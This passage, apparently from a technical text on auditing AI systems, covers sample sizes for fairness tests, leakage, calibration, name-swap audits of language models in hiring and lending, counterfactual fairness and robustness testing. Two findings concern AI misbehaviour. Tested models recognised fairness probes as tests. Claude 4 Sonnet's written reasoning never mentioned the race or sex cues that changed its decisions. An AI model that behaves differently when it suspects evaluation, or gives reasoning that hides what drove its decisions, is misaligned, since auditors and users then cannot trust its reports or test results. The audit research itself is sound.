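If a test set has 10 qualified members of a group and the tool selects eight, the margin of error around 80% is about 25 points. That puts the upper end at an impossible 105%, because the approximation used to calculate the margin is poor for small samples. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 49% to 94%. The tool might be rejecting about half of the group's qualified applicants or almost none of them.

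Comparing two groups takes many more people. Suppose the true rates are 80% and 75%, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The number of qualified people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

For a gap between 80% and 60%, about 80 would be enough. The gap is squared in the formula, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed.

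If a group makes up 1% of applicants and a fifth of its members are qualified, only one applicant in 500 is a qualified member of that group. Finding 1,090 of them takes a random sample of about 545,000 applicants. A sample that large would contain far more people from the other group than the comparison needs, and accounting for that reduces the number of applicants needed to about 295,000. Few employers could collect that many applications, and a panel would have to read them all.

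### Sampling small groups on purpose

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number of cases from each. If a fifth of the large group is qualified, as in the small group, the tester could draw 5,450 people from each and get about 1,090 qualified people per group. The panel would then read 10,900 applications instead of several hundred thousand. But the tester would still need 5,450 applicants from the small group, and an employer with 50,000 applicants a year, 500 of them from that group, would take almost 11 years to receive that many.

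To estimate accuracy for the whole population, the results for each group must then be weighted by that group's share of the population. If the tool is 90% accurate for the large group and 70% accurate for the small one, a sample split equally between them gives 80%, while the weighted figure is 89.8%. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the variance of the weighted estimate as the sum, over all groups, of each group's squared share times the variance of its own estimate.

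Testers can also define strata by characteristics other than demographics. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by how likely the model was to classify them correctly. Cases within a stratum were then alike, so a small sample from each was informative, and the method was up to ten times as efficient as simple random sampling. This helps most with estimating overall accuracy. The number of people in the smaller group usually still limits how precisely testers can measure a gap between groups.

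### Small groups and the burden of proof

Fairness tests often compare a measured gap with a fixed threshold and ignore sampling error. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. It uses a standard large-sample test where each count is at least 30 and a Bayesian test otherwise. On census and criminal justice data, a fixed threshold of ten points flagged some small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance, and missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group.

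Their method also shows when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before its treatment can look significantly worse than average, even if all its members are rejected. At that rate, the chance of 35 rejections out of 35 is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off at each end of a 5% test. Every applicant in a group of 20 could be rejected without the test finding a significant difference.

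A test like this starts from the assumption that the tool is fair, so a vendor who wants to pass has an incentive to test few people. A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on the vendor by requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within the tolerance. Even a fair tool would then need a large sample to pass. If the true positive rate is exactly 80% in both groups, the vendor needs about 1,100 qualified people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five points.

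Tools close to the limit are hard to judge under either rule. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated an auditor who queries a system one case at a time. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data fit the best explanation within the tolerance and the best one outside it, and stops when one fits clearly better. For models near the tolerance, the auditor often reached no verdict within a realistic number of queries. Testing for equal opportunity took more data than testing for demographic parity, because it uses only data on qualified people. *Same Model, Different People* found that changing the numerical settings of the computer running the model changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose confidence intervals contained the five-point threshold, and none of the 43 whose intervals excluded it.

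The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) certified a real gap of 15 points in about 95% of runs when the affected group had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper recommends treating an uncertified group as unresolved rather than as fairly treated. It suggests that an auditor who suspects harm in a group that small examine which features the system uses, how the protected trait could affect the outcome, and the organisation's documented practice. For very small groups, evidence about procedures may therefore be the best available.

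### Audits of many groups

Checking many groups makes false alarms likely. If a tool treats 20 groups equally and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the earlier example, this would raise the number of qualified people needed per group from 1,090 to nearly 2,100.

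Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed less wasteful methods that need only a model's predictions on data held out from training. An auditor can use them to certify a group, stating that the tool performs adequately for it, or to flag a group, stating that the tool performs unacceptably for it. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they apply a stricter standard to certificates.

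For certification, an auditor can use the bootstrap, drawing many new datasets from the test data with replacement. For each one, the auditor recalculates every group's result and records the largest deviation from the original, after adjusting for group size. These deviations determine how wide the margins must be for all the bounds to hold at once, for example with 95% confidence. The method accounts for overlaps between groups, such as women and women under 25, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold together in 90% of trials did so in 84% with 100 cases and about 90% with 1,600.

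The flagging method limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, known as the false discovery rate. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the true gap were within the tolerance. The auditor then ranks the m groups from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last group whose p-value is at most 10% × rank / m, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. On average, no more than about a tenth of the flags should be false.

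Cherian and Candès applied both methods to the COMPAS records. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age whose false positive rates were at least five points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The earlier dispute had focused on race. They also found, with 90% confidence, that among defendants labelled high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. This supports Northpointe's claim that its label was no less precise for black defendants. But precision was substantially below average for women, particularly those under 25.

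An auditor who keeps adding data needs another correction. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time. Chugg and colleagues avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the tool is fair. If the tool is fair, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so reaching that amount is valid evidence of unfairness whenever it happens.

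### Leakage and reused test sets

All these calculations assume that the test data are new to the model. Data leakage occurs when information from the test cases, or information that would not be available in real use, influences the model. In hiring, someone who applied twice might appear in both the training and test data. Or the data might include the name of the final interviewer, which exists only for people who passed the first round.

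Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined predictions of civil war, where researchers believed complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared. In the 2022 preprint, they noted that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. An auditor who reviews only a vendor's written test report could miss the same kind of mistake.

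Using test results to choose between versions is a subtler form of leakage. Suppose ten versions of the hiring tool are all 85% accurate and the test set has 500 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring version will score about 87.5% on average, so a vendor who picks it and reports that score will overstate its accuracy by about 2.5 points. With 5,000 cases, the overstatement would be about 0.8 points.

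Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how several kinds of leakage affected AUC on 2,047 datasets. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It rose by less than 0.005 when the full dataset was used to put variables on a common scale before test cases were set aside, a standard textbook error. Choosing a model by its test results added 0.040 on average. Choosing the best of ten random starting points added 0.045, but this effect vanished in datasets of 5,000 cases. Roth also checked confidence intervals from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Intervals calculated in the usual way contained the true value only 55% of the time instead of 95%, partly because the repeated tests share training data.

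Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) found less cause for concern in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, after training 36,000 image and language models. Choosing a model's settings on the test set always inflated its average score, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on one image benchmark and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model had this advantage, their ranking hardly changed.

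The two results are compatible. Inflation that affects all models equally does little harm to a ranking, but a certificate with a pass mark depends on the absolute score. A tool that is truly 84% accurate could pass an 85% requirement because its developers had seen the test.

Researchers disagree about how much reuse has damaged public benchmarks. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used image collection, than on the original. Roth attributes the drop to years of reuse, whereas Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the old and new images. The models kept their ranking on the new test, which gives some support to the second explanation. If reuse had caused the drop, models tuned more heavily to the old test should have fallen further.

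Benchmarks that report more detail may be easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a benchmark has a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria also grows, even slowly, the required size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is roughly 9 and the square root is 100, ignoring constant factors. A fairness test that returns separate scores for dozens of groups could therefore become unreliable after fewer submissions than one that returns only overall accuracy.

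The safest remedy, which Nessler and colleagues propose, is to draw a new random sample after training. A cheaper one is a lockbox, a portion of the data that nobody touches until the final evaluation. A lockbox gives a clean result only once, because if the tool fails and the vendor adjusts it and tries again, the lockbox becomes another development set.

### Calibration and its measurement

A tool can be accurate yet poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Good calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 35% of applicants are qualified, a tool that gives everyone a score of 0.35 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

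The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts cases into bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the actual share of positives in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share of positives − average score|

Here is an invented example with 100 applicants:

| Score | Applicants | Qualified | Share qualified | Difference | Weighted difference |
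| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08. If the tester uses only two bins, divided at 0.5, the last two rows merge into one bin of 50 people with an average score of 0.68, of whom 60% are qualified. This bin holds half of the applicants and has a difference of 0.08, so the ECE drops to 0.04. The scores and outcomes haven't changed, but merging the rows lets the tool's overconfidence at 0.6 partly cancel its underconfidence at 0.8.

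Using more bins creates the opposite problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool gives everyone in a bin a score of 0.5. If the bin holds ten people, the share who are qualified will differ from 50% by an average of 12 points through chance alone. With 1,000 people, the average difference is about 1.3 points. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so they don't cancel across bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high for this reason, and gives a corrected estimate that subtracts an approximation of the excess. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that tests based on the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often.

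Testers also choose where to put the boundaries between bins. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of scores, but some may be almost empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, but one bin may cover a wide range of scores. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit method tested on synthetic medical data, reports results from both kinds of bins for each group. It also reports the largest error in any bin, which an average can hide. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a second model trained to predict outcomes from the scores, so its accuracy depends on how well that model learns.

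The excess from small bins matters particularly when a tester compares groups. With the same bins, a minority of 100 applicants will usually appear worse calibrated than a majority of 10,000, even if the tool is equally well calibrated for both. For a fairer comparison, the tester can repeatedly draw 100 people from the majority and count how often each sample's ECE is at least as high as the minority's.

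## Experiments that change one personal attribute

If the hiring tool shortlists fewer women, it may be reacting to their sex or to other differences between the men's and women's CVs. Comparing the two groups can't show which, however large the sample. To find out, a tester can copy an application, change only the name, pronouns or stated group, and run both versions through the tool. Both versions describe the same qualifications and should get the same result, so nobody has to judge who is qualified.

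Economists developed this design to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

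Software is easier to test this way because a tool that keeps no memory between requests can score the same CV under two names, whereas an employer who received both versions would notice.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a tester runs n pairs through a tool that answers yes or no. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named version gets a yes, and c the number in which only the black-named version does. Pairs with the same answer for both versions cancel out, so the gap is:

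(b − c) / n

Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job advertisements. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

If names made no difference on balance, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

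χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin here is about 0.3 points, whereas two separate groups of 24,024 applicants would give a margin of about 0.9 points if the tool accepted half of them. Because the four pairs from each advertisement are not independent, Gao and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole advertisements, and their conclusions stayed the same.

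Names can affect decisions even when the gap is zero. If b and c were both 500, a thousand candidates would have received a different answer under another name, so a tester should also report (b + c) / n, the share of decisions that change. Some of these changes may be noise, since language models can give different answers to the same request. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, therefore repeated some requests unchanged for comparison.

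### Generating the pairs automatically

Software engineers know a general form of this method as metamorphic testing, which they use when nobody can say in advance what a program's correct output is. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a program that calculates cosines. A tester may not know the cosine of x, but the program must return the same value for x and 2π − x. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. A fairness test has three steps:

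1. Write a request, such as one to assess a loan application from a male applicant.
2. Change it according to the rule, in this case by replacing "male" with "female".
3. Run both requests and check that the outputs agree as the rule requires.

Reddy and colleagues compare the sentiment and tone of the two replies. The result is meaningful only if the replies should be related in the way the test requires. One of their tests requires the same tone when a request for a software engineer's job description is changed to specify an engineer "of Hispanic descent". A good assistant might object to the second request, since an employer usually can't limit a job to one ethnic group, and the test would count the objection as a fault.

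When a tool reads a form with fixed fields, a program can also write the applications. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, which needs only access to the tool and a list of its fields and their permitted values. It works as follows:

1. Fill in every field at random and record the tool's decision.
2. Change the protected field, such as race, to each of its other values, leaving the remaining fields alone, and run the tool again.
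3. Count the application if any version gets a different decision.
4. Continue until the margin of error, z × √[p × (1 − p) / r], is below the user's limit. Here r is the number of applications so far, p the share counted, and z depends on the chosen confidence level.

The final share is the causal discrimination score. Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree designed to avoid sex discrimination when predicting who earns over $50,000 a year. The rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 points, but changing the recorded sex altered the prediction for 11.27% of the generated people. The tree favoured men in some cases and women in others, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

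Random generation can need many attempts to find a pair with different decisions, so later tools search for such pairs. A survey by Chen and colleagues (2022), also called *Fairness Testing*, describes a common two-phase method. The tool first searches widely for applications whose result changes with the protected field. It then makes small changes to their other fields to find more, on the assumption that similar applications get similar treatment. ADF, a tool for neural networks, calculates which changes would bring an application closer to the cut-off, where changing the protected field is more likely to alter the decision.

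In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) guide the search by estimating which other field has the strongest causal link to the protected one. Their method improved existing search tools in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. But it also counts pairs that differ in both fields, such as age and marital status, so some of the extra cases it finds may have little to do with age.

These searches help developers find faults, but they concentrate on places where faults are common, so they don't estimate how many applicants a tool mistreats. Themis samples at random, but from every possible form, including unrealistic ones, such as one for a 19-year-old with 30 years' experience. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that no such pair exists. For some models, showing that would take a mathematical proof.

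### Language models in hiring and lending

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in Gao and colleagues' audit that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer statistically significant after correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the preferences reversed because companies trained their models to behave acceptably. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their audit included only one model from 2023.

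In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps when they made the hiring task more realistic. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names, and included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers pages. The preference for black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Women also gained over men, generally by less.

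The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but came back when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex for 63 CVs, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Because the instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal calculations of four open models. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between texts about black and white people, and adjusted that activity to the midpoint while the model read a CV. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer who rents a commercial model usually can't do this, because the provider doesn't give access to the model's internals.

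In lending, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (*Hidden in the Reasons*, 2026) found gaps that disadvantaged minorities. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, with the minority share and relative income of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar relative incomes, and the applicant's finances stayed the same.

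Three of the four small open models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version of an application more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected about 55% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and about 34% of the others. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions but generally listed more reasons when it rejected the minority-neighbourhood one. Instructions to avoid bias did not consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. Real lenders had rejected every application in the sample, so the gaps could differ for ordinary borrowers.

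Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that names had little effect in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and shortlisting rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 points. But they used 12 basic profiles in each field, and their rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out small penalties.

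### Why the studies disagree

Llama 3.1 8B favoured black names more than any other model in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, but it penalised minority neighbourhoods more than any other model in the mortgage study. Both results could be correct, because the studies used different tasks and signalled race differently.

The type of output also affects the result. Most of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit preferred women when deciding whom to interview, but when Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, all five gave the male versions higher averages, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The salary study also changed more than one attribute, because its male versions contained words like "decisive" and its female versions words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs that used the same adjectives in both versions, the male name, title and pronouns raised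 the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. They tested three models on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Two auditors who each used only one signal could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they chose different signals.

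The wording of a job advertisement can have a similar effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that open models favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement contained inclusive language and penalised them when it mentioned "cultural fit". Such wording probably doesn't explain Karvonen and Marks's result, because the preference for black and female candidates remained about the same after they removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

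A model may also detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same profile under four names and asked for a ranking, allowing ties. The models ranked all four equally every time. When the models were asked what the request was for, their answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when the profiles differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply reflect identical qualifications. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates profiles of different quality and balanced how names were paired with profiles across many requests. In these rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, which was about as large as any effect of race they measured, or larger.

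A published result about the underlying model is therefore weak evidence for an employer buying a hiring tool. It would be better to run pairs through the tool itself, using the employer's own advertisements and settings, and to randomise the order of candidates whenever the tool ranks several together.

### What a name leaves out

A common objection to these tests is that names signal more than race. They can suggest social class, and age too, because names go in and out of fashion. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of CV screening, cites evidence that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if it is common among the group's highly educated mothers. It therefore treats its results as responses to everything a name conveys. Courtesy titles have the same problem, since "Mrs" signals marriage as well as sex.

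Using many names prevents one unusual name from determining the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of AI-written CV summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. But if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower social class, adding more of them won't separate the effect of class from the effect of race.

Names can suggest class and age as well as race, so a tester who finds that a tool prefers some names may not know whether it is responding to race. The tool is faulty either way, because an employer has no good reason to prefer one name to another. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the model may not have connected the name with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer a user's race and allowed it to answer "unknown", it identified users with distinctively black names as black only 9% to 36% of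 the time, depending on the list of names.

The rest of the application may also reveal the applicant's group. Changing a name leaves the postcode, university, clubs and career breaks the same, so a tool that never reads names will pass a name test even if it responds to those other details. The mortgage study shows that models can react to a neighbourhood's racial composition when race appears nowhere else, although its prompts stated the minority share outright, which is a more direct signal than a postcode. Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added an alumni group from either a historically black university or a mostly white one. Some models favoured the candidates from historically black universities.

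The tester can change these details too, but must then decide which of them an employer may legitimately consider. Universities differ in what they teach as well as whom they admit, and a postcode might matter for a job that requires someone to arrive within 20 minutes.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that takes such connections into account. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, including any differences that group membership would have made to the rest of their record. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts, U the unrecorded background factors and Ŷ the prediction. For every person with X = x and A = a, every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

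P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and recalculating everything it affects. The recalculation requires an equation for each variable and a causal graph, in which arrows show which variables affect which others.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The graph therefore has arrows from race and aggressiveness to car colour, and from aggressiveness to accidents.

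With invented numbers, let A be 0 or 1, let U measure aggressiveness, and let the preference for red be X = U + A. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factor from the record: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recalculate the rest of the record, giving X = 2 + 0 = 2, and make the prediction again.

An insurer that uses X alone predicts a risk of 3 for the real driver and 2 for the counterfactual one. It still charges the driver more because of race, even though it never looks at race. An insurer that uses X − A predicts 2 for both, so its prediction is counterfactually fair.

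An ordinary paired test would give the opposite results. It changes A but leaves X at 3, so the first insurer's prediction stays at 3 and passes. The second insurer's prediction rises from 2 to 3 and fails, even though it uses race only to remove the effect of race on the choice of car.

Someone has to supply the graph and the equations, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. In hiring, sex may affect career breaks, which affect years of experience. The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not influence, but a CV may contain few of those. A variant in *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) lets a change of sex alter the given name but keeps education fixed, because education directly affects job performance. This is much closer to an ordinary paired test. The choice between the two versions depends on whether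 employers should correct for disadvantages that arose before the application, which can't be settled with more data.

### Paired tests and error rates

A tool can pass every paired test and still have unequal error rates, or have equal error rates and fail some of those tests. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 qualified and 100 unqualified of each sex.

The first tool does not receive names or sex. It selects anyone with five years of unbroken experience. This includes 80 of the qualified men but only 50 of the qualified women, because more of the women took a break. It also selects ten unqualified men and ten unqualified women.

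The second tool requires a degree from men and a professional certificate from women. In each sex, 60 of the qualified people have both, 20 have only the degree and 20 have only the certificate, while 10 of the unqualified people have only the degree, 10 have only the certificate and 80 have neither.

| | Unbroken experience | Different requirements by sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate, men | 80% | 80% |
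| True positive rate, women | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate, men | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate, women | 10% | 10% |
| Decisions that change with the stated sex | 0% | 30% |

The first tool rejects half of the qualified women, but changing a name or pronoun would not alter its decisions. The second satisfies equalised odds, yet it rejects a qualified woman with a degree and no certificate but would have selected her if she were a man. McNemar's test would also miss this, because 60 pairs favour the male version and 60 favour the female version, so the tester would have to check the share of decisions that change.

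## Stress tests of robustness, privacy and explanations

Changing the name on a CV, scanning the page or rewording a sentence should not alter a hiring tool's decision. A stress test makes changes like these and measures how far performance falls. Testers can corrupt inputs by a fixed amount, collect inputs from a new setting, or search for the small change that lowers performance the most.

### Corrupted inputs

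Much of the research uses images, because a program can easily damage a picture by a measured amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the ImageNet-C test from ImageNet's validation images. They applied 15 kinds of corruption: three of noise, four of blur, four of weather and lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 damaged versions.

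Raw error rates aren't comparable across corruptions, because fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each corruption:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Suppose that, as fog thickens, AlexNet's error rates are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer model's are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%. The newer model's rates add up to 265 and AlexNet's to 350, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 265/350, or 76%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this ratio over all 15 corruptions, so it measures error relative to AlexNet's and is not itself an error rate.

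A model can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. The relative version subtracts each model's error on clean images from every term. If those errors are 45% for AlexNet and 25% for the newer model, the sums fall to 125 and 140, and the relative corruption error is 112%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases its error more.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real models. ResNet-50, a much better classifier than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7, but relative robustness barely differed between the two. Higher accuracy on clean images didn't always mean a lower mCE. VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but had a higher mCE (88.9 against 84.7).

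The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, but snow affects a traffic camera in Norway more often than one in Spain. A buyer would do better to weight the separate results by how often each corruption occurs at the site. The results also apply only to corruptions that the developers did not train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's own corruptions, and cite evidence that a model trained on one kind of blur does not perform well on others. A hiring tool that its vendor trained on blurred scans could pass a blur test and still fail on creased paper.

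### New hospitals, regions and years

Outside the laboratory, many things change at once, as when a system moves to a hospital with different patients, scanners and laboratory routines. To test how the system handles this distribution shift, the tester needs data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Splitting the images at random doesn't work, because images from the same hospital end up in both the training and test sets. For the hiring tool, the tester could set aside every application to one employer or from the latest year.

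In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how well a model's accuracy before a shift in the data predicts its accuracy afterward. They trained many models on the same data, tested each on familiar and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. R² measures how close the points are to the line, and is 1 when every model lies exactly on it.

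| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | New test set built in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New test set built in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-performing region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
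| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy can fall even when R² is high. Models lost 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test set in the second row. A tester can use the line to predict the size of the loss, but only after measuring several other models on labelled data from the new setting. Where the general pattern holds, a buyer without such data can still expect that the tool that did best on the old test will probably do best on the new one.

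The pattern did not hold for slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. They attribute the differences between hospitals' slides largely to how each hospital stains and photographs tissue. Training on artificially varied images narrowed the spread but did not remove it. A hospital choosing such a tool therefore cannot rely on the vendor's accuracy figure without testing the tool on its own slides.

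Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without them. A tester can measure how often two models give the same answer without knowing which answer is right. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when models' accuracy after a distribution shift is linearly related to their accuracy before it, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. A tester can then fit the line to agreement and use it to predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before. The agreement pattern appears to hold only for neural networks.

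The usual justification for estimating accuracy from agreement assumes that the models are well calibrated as a group. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found poor calibration on two shifted datasets, but agreement still ranked models almost correctly on both. So testers can't rely on a calibration check to decide when the method is safe to use. Accuracy itself can be misleading if the shift also changes how common each class is. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) therefore plots macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight.

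### Searching for the worst change

Random noise is rarely the most harmful change of its size. An adversarial test searches for the worst one, within limits set by a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted changes by a distance. The attacker may replace an image x with any valid image z for which

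d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the images and ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest distance allowed. The most common distance, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, which most people would not notice. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's design and weights.

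A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can try every combination. Testers usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the altered image step by step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update, which for the ℓ∞ distance is:
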